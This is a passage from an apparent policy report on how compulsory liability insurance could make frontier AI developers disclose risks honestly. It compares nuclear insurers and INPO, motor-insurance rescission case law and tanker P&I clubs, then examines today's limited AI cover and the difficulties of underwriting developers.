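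ANI's engineers aim to make claims less likely and to ensure that ANI can defend against those that are made. Breitmaier says they examine radioactive discharges, groundwater, fire protection, waste, transport and emergency plans, as well as workers' training and radiation doses. Much of this concerns small, routine exposures. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that the original insurance was meant for major accidents, but claims over workers' routine exposure were becoming a more realistic source of loss.

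Good records help ANI with such claims. If a former worker blames a cancer on a plant, years of dose measurements may show that the plant was not responsible. Unlike the lawyers in cyber cases, a nuclear insurer therefore has some reason to insist on written measurements, though it presumably has less reason to want a written admission that the measurements were wrong.

### When an operator ignores the inspector

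ANI gives operators its inspection reports and recommendations. If an operator does not fix a problem, its rating factor may rise, which raises its premium. ANI can take much stronger action against serious dangers.

The model policy in the NRC's regulations (NRC, 2022) allows the insurers to inspect the plant and examine the operator's books and records at any time. An inspector who finds a condition that seems unduly dangerous may ask the operator to correct it without delay. If the operator does not comply, the insurers may suspend its cover by notifying the operator and the NRC. The suspension takes effect at midnight on the next business day after the NRC receives the notice.

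The clause gets the insurer's most alarming findings to the regulator without giving the regulator access to the rest of the insurer's files. Because the law requires the cover and no other insurer sells it, suspending a policy comes close to ordering a shutdown, whereas a customer whose cyber insurer cancels a policy usually goes to a competitor.

ANI's policies run until one side cancels them, possibly decades later, when the original application is of little use. The model policy mentions the insurers' reliance on the operator's statements, but ANI can keep checking the plant for as long as it provides cover. It therefore needs the threat of rescission much less than Travelers did with ICS.

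### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Private insurers had $140m of cover available. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and asked them to return any unused money, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. When the last of the litigation ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC, roughly half of the available cover.

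Insurance worked well as compensation, but it did not prevent the accident, even though cover had been compulsory for more than 20 years. Most of the changes that followed came from institutions other than insurers. A presidential commission concluded that operators had to do more than comply with the regulations, and urged the industry to write and enforce its own higher standards. The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

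Meanwhile, the NRC sent more teams of experienced inspectors to examine how plants were managed. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's investigators, these teams visited three plants in fiscal year 1979 and ten in 1981, while the NRC also carried out roughly 6,000 ordinary inspections a year. The NRC also worried that an owner might be unable to pay to clean up its own site, so it began to require property insurance, now at least $1.06bn per site.

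### The mutual insurer and the peer reviewers

Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells this property cover. NEIL is a mutual insurer, so its policyholders own it and share its losses. According to the rating agency AM Best, NEIL may demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if it needs more money, though it has never done so. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral, so a judgment-proof company cannot join just by promising to pay its share. NEIL also uses staff and contract engineers to help prevent losses.

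NEIL's most important contribution to safety may be its rule, noted by Trout, that members must join INPO. INPO has no legal authority over the companies, and membership is officially voluntary. But a conventional plant needs property cover and only NEIL provides it, so joining INPO is close to compulsory.

INPO's reviewers compare each plant with standards above the legal minimum. In 1991 they were fully evaluating each plant about every 17 months. GAO found that member companies and NEIL received the reports, but ANI and the other liability insurers did not. The public could not see them either.

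The NRC stations resident inspectors at the plants. They had to read every INPO evaluation and record that they had done so, but they could not take the reports away, copy them or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

The inspectors read the reports partly to see whether INPO's results matched their own. They also had to check that the company had told the NRC about every significant safety problem INPO had found. Companies have a separate legal duty to report certain events to the NRC, and those reports are public. An operator that admitted a serious problem to its peers but hid it from the government would therefore be taking a considerable risk. An international AI agency could similarly check a developer's official report against an underwriter's private findings without publishing the findings.

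GAO found little evidence that the NRC learned anything new from reading INPO's reports. NRC staff could not name a case in which an inspector had followed up a safety concern from one. They described INPO's findings as very general and said that resident inspectors usually already knew about serious problems. The lack of discoveries could mean that the check deterred operators from hiding problems, or that it was unnecessary because the inspectors were there every day.

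INPO argued that publishing its reports would make plant staff less open and companies more defensive, and that companies would then aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. But secrecy also kept some information from the public. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case concerned a relief valve that could disable a safety system if wrongly adjusted. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

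INPO could also break confidentiality when a company ignored its warnings. Trout describes a case in which it took its warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer then lost their jobs. Managers couldn't pass that penalty on to shareholders, as they could a higher premium.

### Did the insurers make reactors safer?

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, makes a good case that nuclear insurers at least understood the risk. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they seemed to expect roughly one serious accident in 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The latest government-commissioned estimate was one in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* also concluded that the insurers' implied estimates were better than the government's.

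This method is rough. Today's $1.1m premium for $500m of cover would imply that ANI expects to lose the full limit about once in 455 years at a site with one reactor. But ANI returns part of the premium and spends part on running the business, so its true estimate of the risk is probably lower. An insurer that adds a large margin because it knows very little can also look like an excellent forecaster after an accident. With 94 reactors operating, one accident in 400 reactor-years would mean about one every four years, and the United States has had none comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. The insurers may have been right about the reactors of the 1970s, but the same estimate would have been much too pessimistic for later decades.

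The evidence that insurers reduced nuclear risk is mostly correlation. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, presents evidence that nuclear insurance premiums are related to key measures of safety. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) could produce such a relationship just by reading the regulator's reports and charging accordingly, which would price the risk without reducing it. Breitmaier says that when ANI judges whether a new operator is ready, it looks first at the NRC's work and then, when available, at INPO's. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes the company's own inspections as a supplement to those by the NRC and INPO.

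The premiums are also small. The average site paid about $1.5m in 2025, so even a 20% surcharge would cost $300,000 a year, and the operator might get some of that back after ten years. An INPO executive told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that recovering from a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10m, so operators have a much stronger financial reason to avoid shutdowns than to please ANI's inspectors.

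INPO's effect looks larger. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled this effect in 1998 and found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. But the NRC changed its inspections over the same period, and every American electricity company with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO. Without a comparable group of plants outside INPO, nobody can separate its effect from the NRC's with much confidence.

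More inspections did not always reveal more about a plant's safety. In 1982 the NRC cut its management reviews from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. A team doing one of the remaining reviews visited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1984 and did not foresee the equipment failures that later disabled the plant's feedwater system. The NRC then replaced these reviews with detailed inspections of individual safety systems, from design to testing. Inspectors had learned too little about the equipment from a well-managed set of procedures, much as Travelers learned too little about ICS's servers from a signed questionnaire.

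The insurers' clearest contribution to safety was probably Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's requirement that the utilities it insured join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American Nuclear Insurers added another group of inspectors and could suspend cover, but its prices can't explain much of the improvement in safety. The regulator and INPO provided most of the safety oversight that advocates of insurance want underwriters to provide for AI.

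### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say the cap lets nuclear companies avoid part of the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90bn of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8bn, because the second layer would apply separately to each reactor. Victims would depend on Congress for compensation above that limit.

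Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a secure source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all. The strength of this reply depends on the operator's assets. A company with $2bn could never pay $16bn, so its victims are better off when the rest of the industry contributes. A company with $20bn could pay, but under the Act it owes at most $165.9m for each of its reactors, on top of what its insurer pays. The cap protects that company's owners from a loss they would otherwise have borne, which is a subsidy even if the government never spends anything.

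The first layer stops at $500m, so ANI has little financial reason to study what separates a $1bn accident from a $90bn one, much like a cyber insurer with a low limit. Trout notes that ANI's maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957, after inflation. The worst accidents are mainly a problem for the regulator and for the operators who would have to pay for the second layer.

### Why operators could afford to be candid

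Nuclear operators had unusually good reasons to be honest with one another. There were few enough of them for inspectors to visit every plant, and INPO's founders assumed that one accident could ruin the whole industry. For much of this period, electricity companies served separate territories, so a company lost little competitive advantage by warning another about a faulty valve. The technology changed slowly enough for the warning to remain useful for years. Confidentiality made staff more willing to discuss mistakes, and the resident inspector made it harder for managers to use confidentiality to hide them.

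New reactor companies fit this pattern less well. The Camacho article reports that, in April 2026, only one of nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's supplier programme. Several others said they might join, and one adviser said it was too early to commit fully to rules developed for larger plants. ANI does not insure reactors that operate under the Energy Department's authority, and Breitmaier says unfamiliar designs can take its small staff longer to review. Frontier developers resemble these start-ups more than the old electricity companies, because they compete directly with one another and their technology changes quickly.

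The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, says INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. Fewer inspections may be reasonable for companies that have worked with INPO for decades. But if the NRC also inspects the newcomers less, and they stay out of INPO, it will be relying on INPO inspections that those companies don't receive.

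## Cars and oil tankers: cover the insurer cannot void against victims

Rescission can leave victims unpaid because the policyholder lied, so lawmakers and courts have often separated what a compulsory insurer owes the victim from what it owes the policyholder. The insurer pays the victim despite the false statement, then tries to recover the money from the policyholder who made it, which lawyers call recourse.

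### A false name on a car policy

On 20 May 2004 a car and a motorcycle collided in Portugal, and both drivers died. A Swiss compensation fund paid the motorcyclist's family €285,980.54. It then tried to recover the money from the car's owner and from Portugal's guarantee fund, which compensates the victims of uninsured drivers. Both replied that the car had a policy with the insurer Fidelidade. Fidelidade said the policy was void because the person who bought it had falsely claimed to be the car's owner and usual driver.

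The Portuguese courts disagreed about whether the insurer could use this against victims, and the country's supreme court asked for a ruling on EU law. In *Asunto C-287/16* (2017), usually known as *Fidelidade*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an insurer cannot rely on its policyholder's false statements or omissions to avoid compensating the victim of a car it has insured. The guarantee fund did not change this, because it is a last resort for vehicles that nobody has insured. An insurer may refuse to compensate only those passengers who chose to get into a car they knew was stolen. National law may still treat the policy as void between the insurer and the policyholder.

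British law already had most of this rule, but with a large exception. *Road Traffic Act 1988, Section 151* (1988) requires a car insurer to pay a victim who wins a judgment, even if it has avoided the policy. It must pay in full for death or injury, and up to £1.2m for property damage. It may then recover from the policyholder whatever it would not have owed under the policy. But section 152 let an insurer escape this duty by obtaining a court declaration, even after the accident, that a false statement entitled it to avoid the policy. Bevan (2017), in *Inception Deception*, reports that insurers were increasingly using this route, particularly for large claims. When they did, the victim had to claim on worse terms, as if the driver were uninsured, from a bureau that honest motorists fund through their premiums.

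The gap remained for two more years. 12KBW's *Motor insurance the death of a declaration* recounts that a High Court judge decided in 2019 that an insurer could still rely on its declaration, although the British rule conflicted with EU law. The government then changed the rule from 1 November 2019, and the change stayed in force after Britain left the EU. Under the current *Exceptions to section 151*, the declaration helps a car insurer only if the insurer obtained it before the accident, which requires discovering the policyholder's lie before then.

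Bevan expected the reform to cost insurers little, because they were already paying many of these claims under an industry arrangement. So it probably did more to spare victims trouble than to make insurers check their customers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Affaire C-236/23* (2024) took the principle further. A Frenchman had insured a car and declared himself its only driver. The real owner and usual driver was another man with a drink-driving conviction, who crashed while drunk and injured the policyholder, his passenger. The judges held that the insurer had to compensate even the policyholder, and could not then recover the full amount from him, since that would take away his protection as a victim. In the ordinary case, where the liar and the victim are different people, French courts do make the liar repay the insurer.

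The judges allowed an exception if the French court found an "abuse of rights", though they saw no sign of one. In *The Motor Vehicles Insurance Directive and the Nullifying of an Insurance Policy*, Marson and Ferris (2024) fear that insurers' lawyers will use this exception to escape other victims' claims.

American states differ on this. In New York, section 3105, described earlier, normally lets an insurer void a policy over a material falsehood. For car insurance, a traffic law overrides that section, and the insurer may cancel only for the future. In the New York Appellate Division's *Matter of Metlife Auto & Home v Agudelo* (2004), someone had bought a GEICO policy using a stolen identity. GEICO still could not refuse to cover two people hurt in a collision with the insured car, because they had no part in the fraud. The court explained that the rule makes looking for fraud the insurer's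 job, ideally before it sells the policy and otherwise soon after.

New York treats compulsory cover for workplace injuries the same way. In *Matter of Cruz v New Millennium Constr. & Restoration Corp* (Carpinello, 2005), a building contractor had told its insurer that it did only wallboard, interior carpentry and interior painting. Less than two months after the policy began, an exterior scaffold collapsed, injuring or killing 14 of the contractor's workers. The insurer obtained an uncontested judgment voiding the policy, but it still had to pay the workers and their families, because a cancellation for fraud takes effect at least 30 days after the insurer gives notice and never applies to an earlier accident. The insurer might have learned what kind of work it was covering by visiting one of the contractor's sites.

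New York overhauled its car insurance law in May 2026, largely to fight fraud. The summary in *Auto Insurance Fraud and Litigation Reforms Included in Final State Budget*, from the trade body Big I New York, lists no change to the rule on cancellation.

In Michigan, by contrast, *Bazzi v Sentinel* (2018) allowed a car insurer to seek rescission even against an innocent person claiming benefits that the law requires. A judge must first weigh what would be fair between the insurer and the injured person. This leaves victims unsure of being paid and gives insurers some hope of avoiding payment after an accident.

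None of these judgments is evidence that insurers check applicants more carefully where they cannot rescind. A car insurer can spread the cost of undetected fraud over many honest customers, but an insurer of a few frontier developers could not do so as easily.

### Who loses when the liar cannot pay

The developer in the earlier example had a 2% yearly chance of a $1bn loss. It passed itself off as a 0.5% risk, so it paid $5m a year for full cover instead of $20m. The table compares rescission with recourse, assuming that the insurer always proves the lie after a loss and keeps the premium. The insurer's result is the premium minus the claims it expects to pay and not recover, before running costs.

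| Rule and developer's assets | Victims receive from a $1bn loss | Liar's expected yearly cost | Insurer's expected yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission, ample assets | $1bn | $20m | $5m gain |
| Rescission, $200m | $200m | $4m | $5m gain |
| Recourse, ample assets | $1bn | $20m | $5m gain |
| Recourse, $200m | $1bn | $4m | $11m loss |

Recourse does not make the poorer developer more honest. It can lose no more than $200m, whether the insurer demands repayment or the victims sue it directly, so lying still saves it $15m a year for an expected loss of $4m. Even if discovery were certain, lying would stay profitable unless the insurer could recover more than $750m.

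But recourse moves the missing $800m from the victims to the insurer, which gives the insurer a much stronger reason to investigate customers before selling them a policy. Under rescission, an insurer that can reliably void policies after a loss has no financial reason to find a lie early. It earns more from a liar than from an honest customer, because it collects the liar's premium and never pays a claim.

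The difference remains large when the insurer might not discover the lie. If the insurer has a 72% chance of proving a lie, as before, it would expect to lose $0.6m a year on the lying developer with $200m under rescission, and about $12.1m under recourse. If one such applicant in ten lies, an inspection that catches every lie before the sale is worth about $60,000 a year to the insurer under rescission, and about $1.2m under recourse, which would pay for a serious examination.

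If a developer has ample assets, the two rules leave the insurer in the same position, apart from the trouble of collecting. The added reason to check therefore applies mainly to thinly capitalised developers, which liability deters least. Instead of checking, though, an insurer might demand collateral or refuse to cover any developer that could not repay a large claim. Under a mandate, refusing cover would shut down honest small developers along with dishonest ones.

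### A tanker's certificate

Tankers are a useful precedent for AI because one country's mandate has to protect victims in another. The main treaty, the 1992 version of the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage, makes the shipowner liable for oil spill damage without proof of carelessness, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. In return, it caps the owner's liability by ship size. For the largest tankers, the cap is about 90m special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or somewhat more than $120m.

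Article VII of the Convention requires a ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil in bulk as cargo to have insurance, or another financial security such as a bank guarantee, up to its liability cap. In practice, the insurer sends a document called a blue card to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Once the flag state is satisfied that the cover meets the Convention's requirements, it issues a certificate, which the ship carries on board. If the flag state has not joined the Convention, any state that has joined may issue the certificate.

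Other member states must accept the certificate. A state that doubts whether the named insurer could pay may ask the issuing state for consultations. Flag states must not let their ships trade without a certificate, and port states must ensure that tankers of any flag have cover when they enter or leave their ports. The port state's duty applies even to ships from countries outside the treaty, so an owner cannot avoid the requirement just by registering a ship in a lax country. The duty does not apply to a tanker that passes along the coast without calling at a port or terminal.

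The insurer also cannot end a ship's cover immediately. Unless the policy expires, cover must continue for three months after notice of termination is given to the authority that issued the certificate, or until the owner returns the certificate or obtains a new one, if that happens sooner. This gives the authority time to act before the ship sails uninsured.

After a spill, victims may sue the insurer directly, without first winning against a shipowner that may be a shell company with one ship. The insurer may use the defences the owner would have had, such as an act of war, but not the owner's bankruptcy. It may rely on the liability cap even if the owner has lost that right by causing the damage deliberately or recklessly, and it may refuse to pay if the owner's own wilful misconduct caused the pollution. It may not use any other defence it would have had against the owner, such as misrepresentation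 or unpaid premiums. An owner that lied about the condition of its ship may therefore face a claim from its insurer, but the insurer must still pay the fishermen whose nets the oil ruined.

### The clubs behind the certificates

Most of this cover comes from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by shipowners. According to Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, shipowners founded the first club in 1855, after an 1854 British law exposed them to liabilities that ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover. The 12 clubs of the International Group now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10m and jointly buy reinsurance that extends to $3.1bn per claim. The clubs can therefore cover a tanker's capped pollution liability many times over, whereas private nuclear insurance falls far short of the damage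 from the worst accident.

A club cannot void a certificate against victims, so it has good reason to inspect the ship. Clubs typically send surveyors aboard when an older ship applies to join or a ship's claims record looks worrying, and they may insist on repairs. Afroze writes that members must also meet standards for safety, crew training and environmental protection, and that a club can charge higher fees to those that do not, or refuse to cover them. Losing a club's cover is a severe penalty because the clubs insure almost all other shipowners, and an owner would struggle to find another insurer that ports and cargo owners trust.

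Every member of a club pays for a large loss, but in a club with hundreds of members, a careless owner pays only a small part of the losses it causes. Shared ownership therefore reduces moral hazard but does not remove it, contrary to Afroze's argument, which is why the clubs need surveyors. Afroze also credits the clubs with substantial improvements in safety, but governments were tightening the rules on ship design and crew training over the same period.

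The paper proposes similar pools for companies that sell or use AI in finance, healthcare and personnel management, with compulsory membership above a certain scale. A pool would pay victims without requiring them to prove fault, then recover the money from any member that had concealed a known flaw. Here too, the pool could recover only as much as the member has.

### Fake cover for the shadow fleet

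Russia uses a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers to get round sanctions on its oil. Sanctions also keep the main clubs from covering many of these ships, so their owners need insurance papers from elsewhere. In January 2025 the *Eventin*, a suspected shadow fleet tanker carrying about 99,000 tonnes of Russian oil, lost propulsion in the Baltic and drifted until tugs took it in tow.

Some of these tankers carried insurance papers from Ro Marine, a company that gave its address as the Norwegian Shipowners' Association building in Oslo but had no presence there. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Uncovers Russian Scheme for Marine Insurance Fraud* reports that the firm had sent clients a forged letter of approval from Finanstilsynet, Norway's financial regulator. The seal was wrong, the signature was fake, and the letter cited regulations that do not exist. Finanstilsynet went to the police, and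 on 4 March 2025 it ordered the firm to stop operating.

Reuters' *Firm Issued Fake Insurance for Russian Oil Tankers, Norway's FSA Says* (2025) quotes Norwegian authorities as saying that Ro Marine's cover was bogus. TradeWinds reports that the company allegedly supplied papers for more than 250 ships, that there is no evidence it had assets to pay a claim, and that four people face charges in Norway. Ro Marine has denied breaching sanctions.

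*Ro Marine*, on the campaign website Leave Russia, counts at least 76 shadow fleet tankers that passed through the Baltic with the firm's papers. New insurance checks in the Baltic found seven tankers supposedly insured by the firm. The Maritime Executive reports that officials accepted the documents at the time because of the firm's Norwegian address and connections. They had apparently checked that each tanker had a document from a plausible insurer, but not whether the insurer had any money or a licence, which they could have checked with Finanstilsynet.

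Norway has since tried to collect better information. From 11 August 2025, officials asked foreign tankers entering Norway's economic zone for their pollution insurance certificates, under a scheme described in the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Measures against the shadow fleet*. The scheme was voluntary and initially ran for six months. An honest owner loses nothing by answering, but an owner with forged papers can ignore the request or send the forgery. Unless officials then check with the insurer and its regulator, they will mostly learn about ships that were already of least concern.

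A mandate therefore gives owners a second thing to lie about, because those that cannot pass an insurer's survey, or do not want one, may tell the state they are insured when they are not. Careful underwriting cannot prevent this, because these owners never deal with a real underwriter.

### What an AI mandate would have to settle

Forged certificates should be a much smaller problem than at sea because there are so few frontier developers. A regulator could call each developer's insurer, and that insurer's supervisor, every year. Checking whether a genuine insurer could pay would be harder, especially if the developer owned it or had bought cover in a country with weak supervision. An international scheme would need something stronger than the tanker treaty's right to request consultations, such as a common list of approved insurers. The certificate also would not include any information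 about the developer's safety, so an agency that wanted to use insurers' findings would need separate access to them.

Legislators would have to decide whether a developer's wilful misconduct should release its insurer from paying victims, as a shipowner's does. The worst AI accidents might well involve a company that released a model after its own tests had shown it to be dangerous. The insurer would call that wilful misconduct, and victims could lose their cover when they most needed it. Removing the defence would protect victims and give the insurer another reason to read the test results, but insurers would probably charge more or offer less cover.

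Lawmakers would also need to adapt the cancellation rules. New York and the tanker treaty protect people hurt during the notice period, after which the car or tanker is supposed to stop operating unless it has new cover. But a developer cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded. If an insurer discovered a lie in June and its cancellation took effect in September, someone could still misuse the model in December and cause enormous harm. To protect those victims, the law could hold the developer's insurer at the time of release responsible for later harm from that model. Insurers would dislike this because one year's premium would have to cover many years of risk.

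Recourse can hurt victims too, if the policy is small. Suppose the developer with $200m has only a $100m policy and causes $1bn of harm. The insurer pays its $100m and claims it back from the developer, while the victims are still owed $900m. If the insurer's claim ranked equally with theirs, it would take $20m of the developer's assets. A rule that paid victims first would give them that $20m and leave the insurer with its full $100m loss, so the insurer would also have more reason to check.

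The law could let the insurer recover from managers who knowingly signed false answers, as well as from the company. The company's bankruptcy would not protect those managers. No manager could repay $1bn, but many would fear losing their house more than they fear their employer losing $200m. Managers might then avoid learning what their engineers know, so the law would also need to impose a duty to search for information, like the one in the British Insurance Act.

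Finally, legislators would have to decide whether a rich developer could deposit money instead of buying insurance. The tanker treaty allows other forms of financial security. Britain used to let car owners deposit money or provide a security, but the same 2019 regulations ended both options, according to their *Explanatory Note*. A large enough deposit would protect victims as well as a policy would, and would keep the developer's own money at stake. But no underwriter would question that developer about its models, so a mandate meant to produce honest disclosure would have to require an equivalent inspection if it allowed deposits.

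## What frontier developers can buy, and what underwriters can see

A mandate can make developers answer an underwriter's questions only if insurers will sell them cover. The clubs that insure tankers can pay up to $3.1bn on one claim. Frontier developers seem able to buy at most about a tenth of that, and their insurers know far less about an AI model than a club's surveyor knows about a ship.

### What the developers have bought

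The Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks with the help of the insurance broker Aon. Another source who knew the policy said the figure was much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI was facing.

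Newer figures are hard to find. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank report written after July 2026, still relies on the $300m figure. It puts the visible ceiling for frontier developers in the low hundreds of millions, whereas a large company can buy billions of dollars of property cover. (Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification of AI systems, funded the report.)

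OpenAI has considered insuring itself by setting aside some of the roughly $60bn it had raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. CSIS adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly looked into captives, which are insurance companies owned by the business they insure. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber risks since the 2010s.

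A captive insurer would do little to improve disclosure. Its underwriters work for the applicant, and rescinding the policy would only move a loss from one part of the corporate group to another. If a mandate accepted captives, developers would face questions from an outside underwriter only if the captive bought reinsurance, because the reinsurer would then have its own money at risk.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5bn to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not pay the full amount, though EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much came from Anthropic's own funds. The settlement shows how much an AI developer can owe, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because the case concerned how Anthropic had acquired and used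 books, not a model malfunction.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document an American company must submit before first selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also doubts whether insurers have the expertise. Anthropic's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

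Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in an S-1 because investors can sue over risks they omit. Insurance applicants have the opposite incentive, since disclosing a serious risk raises their premium. An underwriter can therefore learn something by comparing a developer's S-1 with its insurance application. The developer would find it hard to tell an insurer that it was unaware of a risk it had described to investors.

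The cover on sale today also costs too little for its price to change a large developer's behaviour. If an insurer charged 2% of the limit for a $300m policy, the premium would be $6m a year. EconoTimes gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as about $16.3bn, a rate at which the company would take in $6m in under two hours. At that scale, neither a discount for better safeguards nor the money saved by lying to the insurer would matter much, and the insurer's power to refuse compulsory cover would matter far more.

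### Exclusions for businesses that use AI

Most news about AI and insurance concerns the banks, hospitals and shops that use other companies' models, rather than frontier developers. In 2025, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced templates for excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers could use them from January 2026. CSIS names AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W.R. Berkley among the companies that have filed AI exclusions with state regulators.

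Berkley's wording is especially broad. It bars cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose its cover if the plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for exclusions.

That figure is a share of requests, and it doesn't mean 80% of policies now exclude AI. An insurer permitted to use an exclusion may leave it out. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its own. Most policies still neither mention nor exclude AI, which the industry calls silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that as of March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, was in silent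 cover. (Trout and several co-authors work for the same AI insurer, and others work for Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI and conventional insurers.) *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies were still silent in September. So the exclusions are mainly an option for insurers when policies come up for renewal. ISO confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

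A court may rule that silent cover does not apply. Meta lost such a dispute in February 2026, when a Delaware court decided that over 20 insurers did not have to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction. However, the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about whether AI can be insured will prove exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber. CSIS describes an early version of this market, with limits of $25m to $50m per customer. Some of these insurers require an audit against a safety standard before they sell cover.

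Insurers with silent cover have not asked their customers about AI, and those that exclude AI have no reason to ask. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 people in the market and found that insurers collected little data on how their customers used AI. Trout and colleagues add that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five told the consultancy Deloitte that it had a mature way of governing AI agents. The gap may exaggerate the underwriters' complacency, since the two surveys put different questions to different people, but the underwriters had hardly any data to support their opinion.

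Exclusions can affect developers indirectly, because a business whose own insurance does not cover its losses from a faulty model may try to recover them from the developer. It will usually recover little. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's terms are comparable, although both companies promise to protect customers against some copyright claims. A hospital that paid OpenAI $200,000 last year could therefore claim at most $200,000 for most kinds of loss. An injured patient has signed no such contract and could sue the developer for the full amount. A developer's largest liabilities are therefore likely to be to people who have no contract with it, whom compulsory liability insurance exists to protect.

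### Why a developer is hard to underwrite

Underwriters normally start with past losses, and AI has produced few useful ones. The losses CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, which a wrong answer from its chatbot cost Air Canada, to Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement. Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, which will eventually help insurers price ordinary claims but won't help them much with catastrophes.

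Suppose five developers operate for four years without a catastrophe. The chance of this is 90% if each developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing one, and 67% if each has a 2% chance. An underwriter who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now put the probability of the lower one at only 58%. Yet the fair premium for $1bn of cover is $5m at the lower rate and $20m at the higher one. It will take decades of accident records to tell which rate is right, so the underwriter has to rely on what it can learn about each developer's models and safeguards.

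Many policyholders may also suffer losses at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If an insurer sold a $100m policy to one of those companies and $1m of silent cover to each of 2,000 businesses that use that company's model, a single defect could cost the insurer $2.1bn. The developer's own policy would account for less than 5% of that loss.

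Such an insurer would have a much stronger reason to inspect the developer than its $100m policy alone would provide. If it excluded AI from the other 2,000 policies, it would lose most of that reason. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from the failure of a model supplier for now, because nobody can price them. This probably protects insurers from insolvency, but it also means that fewer of them will care what developers are doing.

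The same authors think that private insurers could absorb a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. This is much more than any developer can buy today. Insurers may have enough capital in total, but they won't commit much of it to one company whose risk they can't judge.

A developer's risk can also change faster than its policy. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete by themselves doubles about every four months, and at that rate it grows eightfold during a 12-month policy. Aon's Tracey-Lee Kus raised the problem for cyber cover in April 2026, telling Insurance Times that insurers set prices from historical claims and work in 12-month periods. Frontier developers are a harder case because they are building the systems that make last year's assessment of them obsolete.

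Some of the most useful information for an insurer would be about decisions that developers make during the policy year. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). When a policyholder takes such a step, its insurer would want to know why immediately, rather than at renewal. The reporting condition in a developer's policy should therefore name specific events, such as a failed safety test, a pause in training, or the first use of a new model inside the company.

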